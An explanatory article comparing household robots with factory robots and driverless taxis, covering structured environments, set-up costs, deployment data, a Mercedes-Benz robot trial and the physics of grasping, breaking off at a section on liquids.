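# Why household robots have lagged behind factory robots and self-driving cars, and what newer AI methods could change

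## What can factory robots, self-driving cars and home robots do today?

A household robot does physical work in a home, such as vacuuming a floor or folding clothes. Engineers have long wanted to build one that can do most chores in most homes, but so far they have succeeded only with machines that do a single job. Consumers buy tens of millions of robots a year to vacuum rugs and mow lawns, as Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* notes, while general-purpose robots remain rare. Meanwhile, robot arms have become ordinary equipment in car plants, and driverless cars carry paying passengers through cities.

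### Sensing, deciding and moving

Most robots run a loop. Sensors (cameras, laser scanners, devices that measure the angle of each joint) take a reading, a computer uses it to choose a movement, and motors carry it out. The sensors then measure the result and the loop starts again, often many times a second. The program or neural network that turns sensor readings into movements is called the policy. An engineer can write a policy by hand as a set of rules or train one on examples. Anthropic, an AI company that has tested its models on robots, describes one type of trained policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to the motions of a robot arm.

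Robots move for two purposes, navigation and manipulation. Navigation means moving from place to place without hitting things. Manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by touching them, as in grasping, folding or pouring. A driverless taxi only navigates and an arm bolted to a factory floor only manipulates, but a robot that clears a dinner table has to do both.

Roboticists measure the complexity of a robot's motion in degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move. Each usually corresponds to one joint. A self-driving car's computer controls little more than steering and speed. A robot arm needs at least six joints to bring its gripper to any position and angle within reach, because the gripper must be able to move in three directions and turn about three axes. A hand with several jointed fingers can add a dozen more. Each joint is another number the policy must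 compute on every pass through the loop.

A robot's surroundings matter as much as the machine itself. A structured environment is arranged so that a robot meets few surprises, such as a fenced factory cell where every part arrives in the same position. An unstructured environment, of which homes are the standard example, has not been arranged for robots, and its objects, layout and people change without notice. Roads fall somewhere between the two, with lanes and traffic rules but also pedestrians and roadworks. In an unstructured environment a robot needs generalisation, which means success with homes, objects or tasks that were absent from its training. For example, a laundry robot that generalises can fold a stranger's clothes as well as the towels its developers practised with.

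### Automation and autonomy

To set up a welding arm, an engineer typically moves it through the positions for each weld and stores them. The controller then replays the sequence for every car body. Sensors in the arm's joints let the controller correct small errors in its motion, but in the simplest setups they don't change the plan, so if a car body sits five centimetres out of place, the arm welds the wrong spot. Repeating a programmed motion in this way is automation. An autonomous robot chooses its actions based on what it senses, as a driverless car does when it waits for a pedestrian to cross.

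Robots can also be teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them, often from a distance. On video, a teleoperated robot can look exactly like an autonomous one, so a clip of a robot doing housework proves little about what it can do on its own unless the clip's makers state whether a person was controlling it.

Most factory robots are automated rather than autonomous. *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), leaves out the large majority of installed industrial robots because they follow scripted or teleoperated routines. "More capable" therefore means different things in the three settings. A good factory arm is fast and precise, and it repeats one motion for years. A good driverless taxi makes few kinds of movement but has to choose them safely in traffic it does not control. For a home robot, Rivière and Denain argue, the range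 of things it can do and how well it copes with change matter more than speed and reliability on any one task. Owners will not want to retrain it whenever they buy new pans. Calling factory robots "ahead" of home robots compares machines that do different work, and much of the factory lead comes from robots that could not do household work.

### A short history

Unimate, the first industrial robot, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it followed a stored sequence of movements to lift hot castings out of a die-casting machine. The first home robot to sell in large numbers, the Roomba vacuum cleaner from the American company iRobot, came out in 2002. Early Roombas had no map. They moved in spirals and straight lines, turned when they bumped into something, and relied on eventually covering most of the floor.

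Three contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, did much to advance driverless cars. In the first, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven and a half miles along a desert course of more than 140 miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car was the fastest. In 2007, six teams completed a contest on the streets of a disused air base, where vehicles had to obey road rules and deal with other traffic.

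Household manipulation reached a milestone in 2010, when Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had a two-armed robot fold towels it had not encountered before. The robot picked a towel from a pile, turned it in front of its cameras to find the corners, and folded it on a table. It succeeded in all 50 attempts but took an average of just under 25 minutes per towel.

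### Factories and warehouses

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the most commonly used count of factory robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, puts the number in use in 2025 at a record 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. Most factory robots stand in one place and weld or position components.

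Warehouses have gone further towards autonomy. Amazon has more than a million robotic units, though most have limited autonomy, according to Rivière and Denain. One exception is Vulcan, an arm that picks goods from storage pods and stows them, adjusting its grip to items as different as a book and a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed in a zone without people, and requests human help with items it cannot handle. Stretch, a robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers on its own once an employee has brought it to the right spot. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

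Humanoid robots, which have two arms and usually two legs, are still rare. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size ones in 2025, and most current uses are specialised and often need a remote operator. Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, does useful work carrying containers around warehouses, but this too is a single job in a predictable setting.

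### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the best-documented robotaxi service. It was open in 14 US cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), and it gives more than half a million rides a week. Regulators' data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there.

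Waymo's safety record is good. In an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. In Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software and the cars keep changing, so older miles may be weak evidence about the present system.

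Roadworks still cause trouble for self-driving cars. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after three of its cars entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. Staff can help a car remotely when it runs into problems, so Reimer prefers to call the technology "highly automated" rather than autonomous.

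The Chinese internet company Baidu had taken its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, to 30 cities worldwide by October 2026. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), an article from the Chinese business press, cautions that some of these cities are still at the testing stage. In Wuhan, its showcase city, Apollo Go stopped taking paid orders after a number of its cars broke down in service in late March. In November it was running road tests there to prepare for a phased return. Driverless taxis are a real business, but they still depend on local conditions and human help.

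### Homes

Homes have more robots than factories do. IFR reports that suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. Nearly all of them probably do only one or two jobs, since robots for domestic tasks such as floor cleaning and lawn mowing made up 97% of consumer sales the year before. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), which gives that share, recorded only 536 sales of robots for care at home, a task with less structured surroundings and stricter safety requirements.

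These totals are rough because IFR surveys a sample of suppliers that varies from year to year, and it strongly discourages comparisons between its reports. In IFR's *2.1 million domestic floor cleaning robots sold in 2023*, floor cleaners make up 57% of domestic robots, which implies fewer than 4 million domestic robots in total. The following year's report gives about 20 million consumer robots but growth of only 11%, so most of the difference must come from a change in the sample.

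Modern robot vacuums are autonomous in the sense used here. Many map the rooms, plan a route and steer around chair legs, which makes them more autonomous than a welding arm that costs many times as much. But they only navigate, and cannot pick up a sock in their way. Home robots therefore lag behind factory robots and self-driving cars mainly in manipulating objects.

A few general-purpose home robots with arms are on sale or close to it. The robotics companies 1X and Sunday are two examples. 1X offers its humanoid Neo for $20,000, or $500 a month, while Sunday was still testing an early version of its robot in February 2026. It is hard to establish how much these robots can do without help. 1X has shown Neo watering plants, for example, but Rivière and Denain judged that the robot did not appear to be working autonomously.

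### Epoch AI's comparison

Because demonstrations are such poor evidence, Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 concrete tasks instead. For each task they took whichever robot did best, whatever its shape, and looked at its reliability, speed and cost, and at whether it coped with new places and objects. They then placed the task on a scale with five stages:

- Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
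- Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in the lab: robots have shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability in controlled settings.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value.

| Stage | Industrial tasks | Household tasks | Navigation tasks |
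|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | None |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
| Pilot deployment | None | None | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
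| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | None | Underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks have moved beyond the laboratory, but none of the six household tasks has. (Driverless taxis are not among the 14 tasks, but Rivière and Denain describe them as widely deployed.) Excluding scripted machines, four of the five industrial tasks are also still in the laboratory, spread over the same stages as the household tasks. The exception is picking and placing, a simple task that companies can design a warehouse around. So factories do not have a general lead in autonomous manipulation that could carry over to homes.

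The ratings depend on how demanding Rivière and Denain made the criteria, which varies by task. Cooking includes learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot has managed. For laundry, a robot can be ten times slower than a person and still pass. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, or about one every 100 seconds, while the Berkeley robot needed 25 minutes for a towel. DYNA's robots have since folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients. Laundry is still rated "validated in the lab" because a household's washing is far more mixed than a stack of identical towels.

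The ratings date from February 2026, and expert judgement in this field can become outdated quickly. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of household challenges for robots, such as turning a key in a lock and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Robots met them within months. Holson had assumed that several would require a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he concedes that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. Rivière and Denain had already taken account of results on these challenges from the company Physical Intelligence and were less impressed. The company's robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average, and the one that turned the key had not been shown to work on any other lock.

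## Why did robots succeed first in factories and on roads?

Most of the robots that work well today depend on people making the task easier before the robot starts. If a factory needed a robot to turn one key in one lock, an engineer would bolt the lock to a table, stand the key in a holder and program a single motion. The robot would never have to open a different lock. Factory engineers simplify tasks deliberately. For driverless cars, much of this simplification already existed, because human drivers also need lanes, signals and rules.

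### Inside a factory cell

A welding cell on a car line goes through the same steps for every car. A conveyor brings in a section of the body and stops. Steel pins slide into holes in the metal and position the part, usually to within a millimetre. Clamps then press the sheets together so they cannot shift. Once sensors confirm the clamps have closed, a controller starts the robot. The arm carries a welding gun to the first stored position, where the gun squeezes the sheets between two copper electrodes and passes a current that melts the metal between them. The arm repeats this at its remaining positions, then the clamps open and the next section moves in.

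In a factory, a set of pins and clamps called a fixture holds each part in a known position. The robot arm therefore does not need cameras and software to recognise a door panel, work out which way up it is or choose where to grip it. Industrial arms can return to a stored position to within about a tenth of a millimetre, but that precision would be of little use if the panel could lie anywhere on the table.

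High-volume picking and placing works in much the same way. In their assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain give the example of a pharmaceutical plant where a robot moves vials between fixed positions. A track or vibrating feeder typically lines up the parts beforehand, so each one reaches the pick-up point upright and facing the same way. The gripper can be a suction cup or a pair of shaped fingers, since it only holds one kind of object. If a sensor detects that a vial is missing, the cell skips a turn or stops.

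A fast factory arm with a heavy welding gun could kill someone, and the simplest arms cannot detect a person nearby. Engineers therefore fence off the robot's work area and connect the gate to the controller, so that opening the gate stops the arm. The robot then does not need a way to respond when a child runs past or a colleague reaches across.

But a cell set up this way does only one job. When a new car model arrives, engineers have to build new fixtures and store new positions, even though the arm could make almost any motion within its reach.

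### Spreading the cost of a set-up

Whether a cell is worth building depends largely on how often it will repeat its task. If set-up costs S and the robot does the task N times, each repetition costs S/N, plus electricity, wear and supervision.

If fixtures, fencing, programming and testing cost a hypothetical $200,000, the cost per use depends on how often the robot repeats the task. A factory cell that finishes a cycle every 30 seconds and runs 20 hours a day completes 2,400 cycles a day, so it reaches a million in about 14 months, at a setup cost of 20 cents per cycle. A household chore done 300 times a year reaches 3,000 repetitions in a decade, at a setup cost of about $67 each.

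| Where the set-up serves | Times the robot does the task | Set-up cost each time |
|---|---|---|
| One factory cell | 1,000,000 | $0.20 |
| One chore in one home, over ten years | 3,000 | $66.67 |
| The same chore in 1,000 homes, over ten years | 3,000,000 | $0.07 |

To match the factory's 20 cents, the set-up for one chore in one home would have to cost no more than $600, and a household that wanted twenty chores done would need twenty set-ups. The last row shows that the cost per chore drops below the factory's if the same programming works in a thousand homes without fresh work in each. Generalisation therefore affects the price of household robots as well as their convenience. A robot that an engineer must adjust for every kitchen would be unaffordable even if it worked perfectly afterwards.

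The same calculation explains why robots are scarce in some industrial work, where tasks repeat less than they do in a typical factory. According to Epoch AI, one view is that more dexterous robots would add little, because manufacturers have already split their work into specialised tasks for narrow machines and thinking tasks for people. The opposing view is that more general robots would bring automation to smaller operations that cannot justify a custom assembly line. The calculation gives some support to the second view, because a workshop that makes 500 of each product has the same problem as a household. Building sites are even harder to automate because they change constantly, and most construction robots handle a single step such as bricklaying or demolition.

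### Appliances that enclose the task

Homes contain successful automation, and most of it follows the factory's method. A dishwasher is a closed tub with racks that hold plates upright and apart, much as a fixture would. A pump drives hot water and detergent through rotating arms, which spray the plates without the machine having to locate them. Because this process treats every plate alike, the dishwasher doesn't have to find the dirt, pick an angle and scrub, as a person at a sink does.

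People still do the parts that require varied handling, such as scraping the plates, loading and unloading the dishwasher, and putting the plates away. They have also adapted their possessions to these machines by buying dishwasher-safe crockery and clothes labelled with washing temperatures. The rest of the kitchen didn't have to be redesigned, because the machine works only inside its own tub, which the manufacturer controls. The tub is the same in every home with that model, so the manufacturer can spread the design cost over a very large number of machines.

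In *What the Home of the Future is Missing Today*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), roboticist Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University suggests that a "smart" dishwasher or washing machine could qualify as a robot, because it senses something, makes a decision and acts physically on the result. By that definition, household robots are already common. But these appliances depend heavily on their enclosures, and even an advanced dishwasher cannot fetch a cup from the next room.

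A robot vacuum is a partial exception, because it works in the open, among the furniture. It still needs a flat floor that its owners have cleared. In the ASME article, Kayt Sukel describes a friend who loved her Roomba for most of a year, then got rid of it immediately after it ran into cat mess and ruined a carpet.

Humanoid robots are meant to work without such preparation. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, attributes much of the excitement about them to the idea that a humanoid could take over an existing job without anyone changing how the work is done. He points out that humanoids would then have to be as good as people at handling objects. The history of appliances shows a cheaper way to automate any chore that can be done inside a box, but many chores, such as unloading the dishwasher, cannot be done that way.

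### Warehouses as a middle case

In a warehouse, the goods vary but nearly everything around them stays the same. Amazon's picking arm, Vulcan, works at a fixed station with storage pods whose compartments have a regular layout, so it does not have to search the building for an item. The arm can make only very limited horizontal and vertical movements. Because so little else varied, Vulcan's engineers could concentrate on gripping the item.

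Stretch, the Boston Dynamics robot that unloads containers, has less variety to deal with because the goods are packed in boxes. The boxes differ in weight, but the arm always handles cardboard in much the same shape, whatever is inside. Epoch AI estimates that a Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000 and notes that it appears to work faster than a person. Warehouses like those of the clothing company Gap, which uses the robot, can recover that cost over a steady supply of containers. An employee must bring the robot to each container, but this is a small burden because many employees already work in the building.

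Imperfect reliability is also acceptable when staff can deal with a robot's failures. If a robot arm handles 99% of items successfully, ten in every thousand need a person's attention, and one worker can look after several arms if the failures are spread out. In a home, the only person available to help is usually the customer, who bought the robot to avoid doing the work.

Companies will rebuild a site to suit robots, which few families would do to their kitchen. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre, near Toronto, with robots, even though the site handles nearly half of the retailer's online orders in the country.

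Robots can manage some quite difficult handling when enough of their surroundings are fixed. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Epoch AI finds this notable because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. But the robots on a battery line handle the same few connectors repeatedly. Rivière and Denain looked for a robot that had connected the cables inside an ordinary desktop computer, where space is tight and the view is poor, and found that none had attempted the full job.

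### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a neural network that outputs robot movements and is built on a network that understands images and text. Google DeepMind tested the model with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, which makes the humanoid robot Apollo 2. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

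The robots did kitting, which means gathering the parts a production line will need and setting them out in order. They picked loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line would use them and placed each in the right container. One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

The brackets were loose, so the robot had to find and grasp each one as it lay, whereas in a conventional welding cell a feeder or a worker would have lined them up first. Much else stayed fixed, including the kind of part, the bin and the containers. The robot also needed preparation for the job. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says that performance rose markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly on the real production line, as 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, an article in the Chinese press.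 Some of the set-up cost therefore moved from steel fixtures to training, which may well be cheaper to change for a new bracket.

A 96% success rate means one failure in 25 attempts. If a line needed a bracket every 30 seconds, the robot would fail about every 12 minutes, compared with about once in eight hours at 99.9%. The real interval is unknown because, as 宋 notes, the companies did not disclose the pace of the line, the length of the task or the number of trials. The number of trials matters because a robot with a true success rate of 90% would, by luck, score at least 96% in more than a quarter of tests of 25 brackets. Mercedes-Benz and its partners describe the project as a proof of concept, which seems accurate.

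Success rates were much lower on less restricted tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's own figures for the previous model on an Apollo robot, which succeeded in 76.3% of general pick-ups from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. Part of the difference must come from the newer model, and the robots had different hands, so these numbers cannot isolate the effect of the factory. However, hands are unlikely to explain everything, because the older model succeeded in only 74.2% of general picking and placing tasks on another robot with simple two-fingered grippers.

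### What makes driving easier to automate

Cities did not lay out their roads for robots, but driving still suits a computer in several ways. Most importantly, a car only has to touch the road and should keep its distance from everything else, which leaves room for error. An American freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about two, so a centred car can drift about 80 centimetres to either side before it leaves its lane. Epoch AI notes that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. Simulations of navigation also match reality more closely because they don't have to reproduce contact forces, so developers can rehearse a dangerous situation many times on a computer.

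A car also has few controls. If each control had ten settings, steering and speed would allow 100 combinations at any moment, the six joints of a robot arm would allow a million, and two arms would allow a trillion. With more joints, a policy has more to learn and more can go wrong, even though it doesn't try the combinations one by one.

A household robot also has to do many more kinds of tasks than a self-driving car. Driving to an airport takes the same skills as driving to a school, so practice on one route helps with the other, whereas a robot that practices folding shirts learns little about scraping a pan.

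People are more predictable on roads than in homes because traffic rules constrain their behavior, according to Siddharth Srivastava, who directs a robotics laboratory at Arizona State University. He notes in the ASME article that a home has no lanes or traffic lights and that its occupants are "wildly unpredictable". Behavior is also less constrained in a hotel corridor than on a street. Steve Cousins, whose company Relay Robotics makes delivery robots for hotels, recalls watching through a robot's cameras on its first day in service as a barefoot three-year-old came over to hug it. His team learned that they could not assume people would wear sturdy shoes or keep to certain areas, and that drunk guests try to knock the robot over but usually pick it up again.

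Before Waymo offers rides in an area, its staff build a detailed map showing the position of lanes, kerbs and signals. Each car then compares its sensor readings with the map to work out where it is and what has changed. Robot vacuums also make maps, but a floor plan doesn't show where someone put down a mug this morning, and a map of one flat serves only one customer. Map-making is another set-up cost, but Waymo can spread it over many rides because all its cars in San Francisco use the same map of the city.

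When a driverless car cannot work out what to do, it can often slow down or stop and ask for help. Waymo's Fleet Response team looks at the situation remotely and advises the car. Stopping works less reliably for a robot that is halfway through lifting a full saucepan.

Finally, ordinary drivers produce useful data just by driving. A car with cameras can record the road ahead and how the driver steered and braked, which is close to what a driving policy has to learn. No comparable record exists of how people use their hands when they do housework.

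Empty or orderly surroundings have helped other vehicles too. Caterpillar and Komatsu have supplied thousands of autonomous haul trucks to remote mines, where the roads are private and there are few pedestrians. NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity completed 72 flights on Mars without a live pilot, since radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Delivery robots on pavements have more difficulty. Epoch AI describes them as reliable overall, but they operate only in small zones and occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road.

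### How well the comparison holds up

These advantages have made it possible for Waymo's cars to crash less often than human drivers on streets the company had chosen and mapped. At the crash rates in the independent study, driving 13,500 miles a year would lead to one crash every 58 years for Waymo's cars and one every 18 years for human drivers.

The freeway pause of November 2026 fits the same explanation. Roadworks turn a few hundred metres of road into an unstructured environment, where cones replace the painted lanes, the map is out of date, and an officer's signal overrides the usual rules. Waymo could fall back on city streets, but a household robot cannot retreat to an easier part of the building because dealing with clutter is part of its job.

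Roads are still harsher than homes in speed, weather and the consequences of a mistake. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers 29 metres every second among other fast vehicles, and an error can kill. A laundry robot can stop for as long as it needs to plan its next move. Epoch AI argues that a household robot could be five times slower than a person and still be valuable, provided it works while the owner is out.

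Driverless cars were also slow and expensive to develop, and so far only a few companies with very patient owners have succeeded. More than twenty years separate DARPA's first desert race from Waymo's present service, and the industry once expected to be selling autonomous cars by 2020. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in 2024. Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022. Even at Waymo's half a million rides a week, or 26 million a year, recovering $1 billion of development spending from one year's rides would take about $38 per ride.

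Self-driving cars succeeded before household robots even though driving mistakes are more dangerous than household ones, which usually do no more harm than breaking a plate. Matthias Plappert, a robotics researcher formerly at OpenAI, has argued that driving is the easier problem. Driverless cars could already handle an ordinary street fairly well when their developers began the long work of removing rare errors. Household robots still often fail in ordinary cases, as Physical Intelligence's average of about 52% on Holson's challenges showed. A customer's willingness to forgive one broken plate a month doesn't help if the robot drops one in every load.

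It is less clear how reliable a household robot would need to be. In *Beyond the CES hype*, Jason Corso (2026), a University of Michigan roboticist who also co-founded an AI company, sets the same standard for homes as for roads. He wants robots to function safely and efficiently 99.999% of the time, because one mistake could mean a burner left on, a missed pill or a fall in the shower. A robot that handles 100 objects a day and fails once in 100,000 would make one mistake in nearly three years. At 99.9% reliability it would make one every ten days, and at the Mercedes-Benz trial's 96%, four a day. Corso's standard seems right for handling pills or using a stove, but far too strict for picking up socks. Developers of household robots can therefore start with chores where mistakes do little harm, an option carmakers never had.

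### Whether homes can copy the carmakers

Corso thinks developers should take household tasks one at a time, as the car industry did with driving. Ten years earlier, he writes, cars had basic cruise control, which holds a set speed. Carmakers then added adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, and systems that follow a lane. He describes an autonomous car as several AI systems working together. Homes have had no similar progression, and more than two decades after the first Roomba, most smart devices still don't move around or physically handle anything. He advised visitors to CES, the annual consumer electronics show, to look past the walking humanoids and notice the window washers and snowblowers.

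Cousins reached a similar view from experience. He thinks it is a mistake to start with a general-purpose design, because it adds so much complexity that the robot never becomes useful. He prefers to start with the simplest worthwhile job and add to it. What happened to earlier companies supports his advice. Henny Admoni, who studies robots that assist people at Carnegie Mellon University, told ASME that most companies that had tried to build a robot for chores no longer existed or had sold their intellectual property to bigger companies.

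The analogy has two problems. First, cruise control and lane following ran on the same car and the same roads, so each addition gave engineers better sensors and more recordings for the next. A window-washing robot and a laundry-folding robot share almost no hardware, so progress with one may do little for the other. Second, household robots compete with simpler machines. Epoch AI observes that purpose-built automation will outperform a robot trained on a single task, and purpose-built machines already do most of the chores they can enclose, such as washing dishes and clothes. The remaining chores are fetching, sorting and putting things away between machines. These are hard to divide into separate products because each needs the same general ability to pick things up.

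Carmakers also had the advantage of improving a product people already owned and used. People will buy and drive a car with mediocre lane following, generating data while the feature improves. A household robot with mediocre hands has little other use, although a company can have remote operators do what the robot can't.

Corso has doubts about that last option. He compares driverless cars with early passenger lifts, which frightened people so much that human operators stayed on board long after buttons could replace them. He credits those operators with building public trust in lifts, and Waymo's remote staff play a similar role. In the home, he writes, "another human is not the answer", because a robot's cameras would reveal so much about a family. If he is right, household robots must manage with less outside help than cars receive, while doing work that requires contact with objects.

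## Why is it hard for a robot to handle household objects?

A robot usually lifts a drinking glass by pressing two fingers against opposite sides, so that friction between the fingertips and the glass carries the weight. The glass slides out if the fingers press too lightly and may break if they press too hard. The right force depends partly on things a camera cannot measure, such as how slippery the glass is.

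### The physics of a grasp

Tedrake (2020), in *Robotic Manipulation*, a set of lecture notes for a course at MIT, uses the standard rule for friction:

F ≤ μN

Here N is the force pressing two surfaces together, F is the force along the surface, and μ (the coefficient of friction) is a number that depends on the materials. The surfaces stick if friction within this limit can hold them still, and otherwise they slide.

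When a robot holds a 0.3 kg glass between two fingers, each finger must support half the weight, about 1.47 newtons. If the coefficient of friction between a rubber fingertip and dry glass is 0.4, each finger must press with at least 1.47 / 0.4 = 3.7 newtons, roughly the weight of a can of soup. If water lowers the coefficient to 0.15, the minimum rises to 9.8 newtons, the weight of a litre of water. Filling the glass with 0.3 kg of water doubles both forces.

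| Glass | Minimum force per finger, dry (μ = 0.4) | Minimum force per finger, wet (μ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, 0.3 kg | 3.7 N | 9.8 N |
| With 0.3 litres of water, 0.6 kg | 7.4 N | 19.6 N |

If a robot squeezed every cup and glass with 20 newtons to avoid dropping them, a sturdy tumbler would probably survive, but a paper cup would collapse and a thin wine glass might crack. A robot that grips more gently has to detect quickly when its grip is too weak. Friction is usually weaker once surfaces are sliding, so a force that would have held a still glass may not stop a moving one. A glass in free fall drops five centimetres in a tenth of a second.

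The direction of the push matters too. A fingertip slips if it pushes at too large an angle from the perpendicular to the surface. The limit is about 22 degrees at μ = 0.4 but only 8.5 degrees at μ = 0.15. Roboticists call the range of directions without slipping the friction cone. An upside-down tumbler in a dishwasher narrows towards the top, so its sides lean away from the fingers. If the glass is wet and its sides lean by more than 8.5 degrees, two fingers cannot lift it by squeezing, however hard they press.

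Two hard fingertips also leave the glass free to swing around the line between them, like a bucket on its handle. A grasp that can resist pushes and twists in every direction has what Northwestern University's robotics course calls force closure. Soft fingertips help because they touch the glass over an area instead of at a point, and extra fingers also spread out the contact.

### Why contact is hard to predict

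A finger one millimetre away from a glass exerts no force on it. Once they touch, the force rises steeply as the finger moves further. If a fingertip's rubber pad takes 5 newtons to compress by each millimetre, the robot has to move the finger 0.74 millimetres past first contact to press with 3.7 newtons. If its estimate of the glass's position is off by one millimetre, the finger either misses the glass or presses with 8.7 newtons.

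A robot's hand can easily be off by about a centimetre. On a 70-centimetre arm, a one-degree error at the shoulder moves the hand by 1.2 centimetres. Factory arms avoid much of this error because they stand on a solid floor. In Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build*, the roboticist Ayonga Hereid says accuracy drops considerably when an arm rides on a moving base, as it must in a home.

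Contact also makes movements harder to plan with the usual methods. Many planning programs start with a rough plan and make small changes that improve the result. But if the planned path of a finger misses a cup entirely, shifting it slightly has no effect on the cup, so the program has no basis for choosing a direction. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) describes this problem and a common remedy, calculating with a smoothed version of the physics. Plans made this way often fail because the real finger loses contact too early.

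A robot must also choose a sequence of contacts with the object. Each fingertip can be off the object, touching it without slipping, or sliding along it, so five fingertips have 243 possible combinations. A plan with three stages has more than 14 million possible sequences. *Simultaneous Contact Selection and Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation with Cascaded Optimization* (2026) cites this rapid growth as one reason that planning contact is difficult. People make such choices without noticing, for example when they let a pen slide through their fingers to adjust their grip.

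Neural networks can learn about contact from examples, but abrupt changes make this harder. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) trained networks to predict how a 10-centimetre cube would tumble and come to rest. They simulated 10,000 throws at each of three levels of hardness. For longer-term predictions, learning from the hardest contacts was about 100 times less data-efficient. Networks tend to fit smooth curves to data, but a hard cube's speed changes almost instantly when it lands. A tiny difference in its landing angle can also change which way it topples.

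Real objects may be less predictable, since even the hardest simulated cube sank 12 millimetres into the floor. (Such errors also affect how well robots can train in simulators.) A robot can still put a cup on a shelf without predicting every bounce, by approaching slowly, using soft fingertips and correcting its motion as it goes.

### Cloth and bags

Six numbers describe a rigid object's position and orientation. A towel modelled as a grid of 20 by 20 points takes 1,200, three for each point, and they change whenever the robot pulls on a corner. Folds also hide much of the towel from view.

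Although cloth is hard to model, towels are forgiving in other ways. They don't break, and the roboticist Benjie Holson estimates that a precision of one to three centimetres is enough to fold them. A robot can also fold them by pinching and pulling, without controlling each finger separately. This helps explain why robots have progressed further with laundry folding than with many other household tasks.

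Other soft objects need more careful handling. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence's robots attempted Holson's household challenges. The robots learned to turn a sock inside out from about eight hours of data, although the shape of the gripper made this difficult. They also learned to use a dog-waste bag, which meant separating the thin edges, pulling the bag over the gripper, picking up the contents and turning the bag inside out. But they could not hang an inside-out dress shirt because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

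### Transparent and shiny objects

Many robots measure distance by projecting a pattern of infrared light and recording where it lands. Light that passes through a drinking glass lands on the table behind it, so the glass can be partly or wholly missing from the robot's 3D picture. A polished pan reflects the light elsewhere, which can leave a hole in the picture or create a false surface.

Ordinary colour cameras record clues such as the rim of a glass and its highlights, and a neural network can learn to use them. A robot can also close its fingers slowly until they meet resistance. 1X, the company behind the home robot Neo, argues that vision alone is not enough for many tasks with small, transparent, soft or hidden objects. 1X has an interest in making this argument because it sells hands with touch sensors, but transparent objects do pose a real optical problem.

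### Liquids

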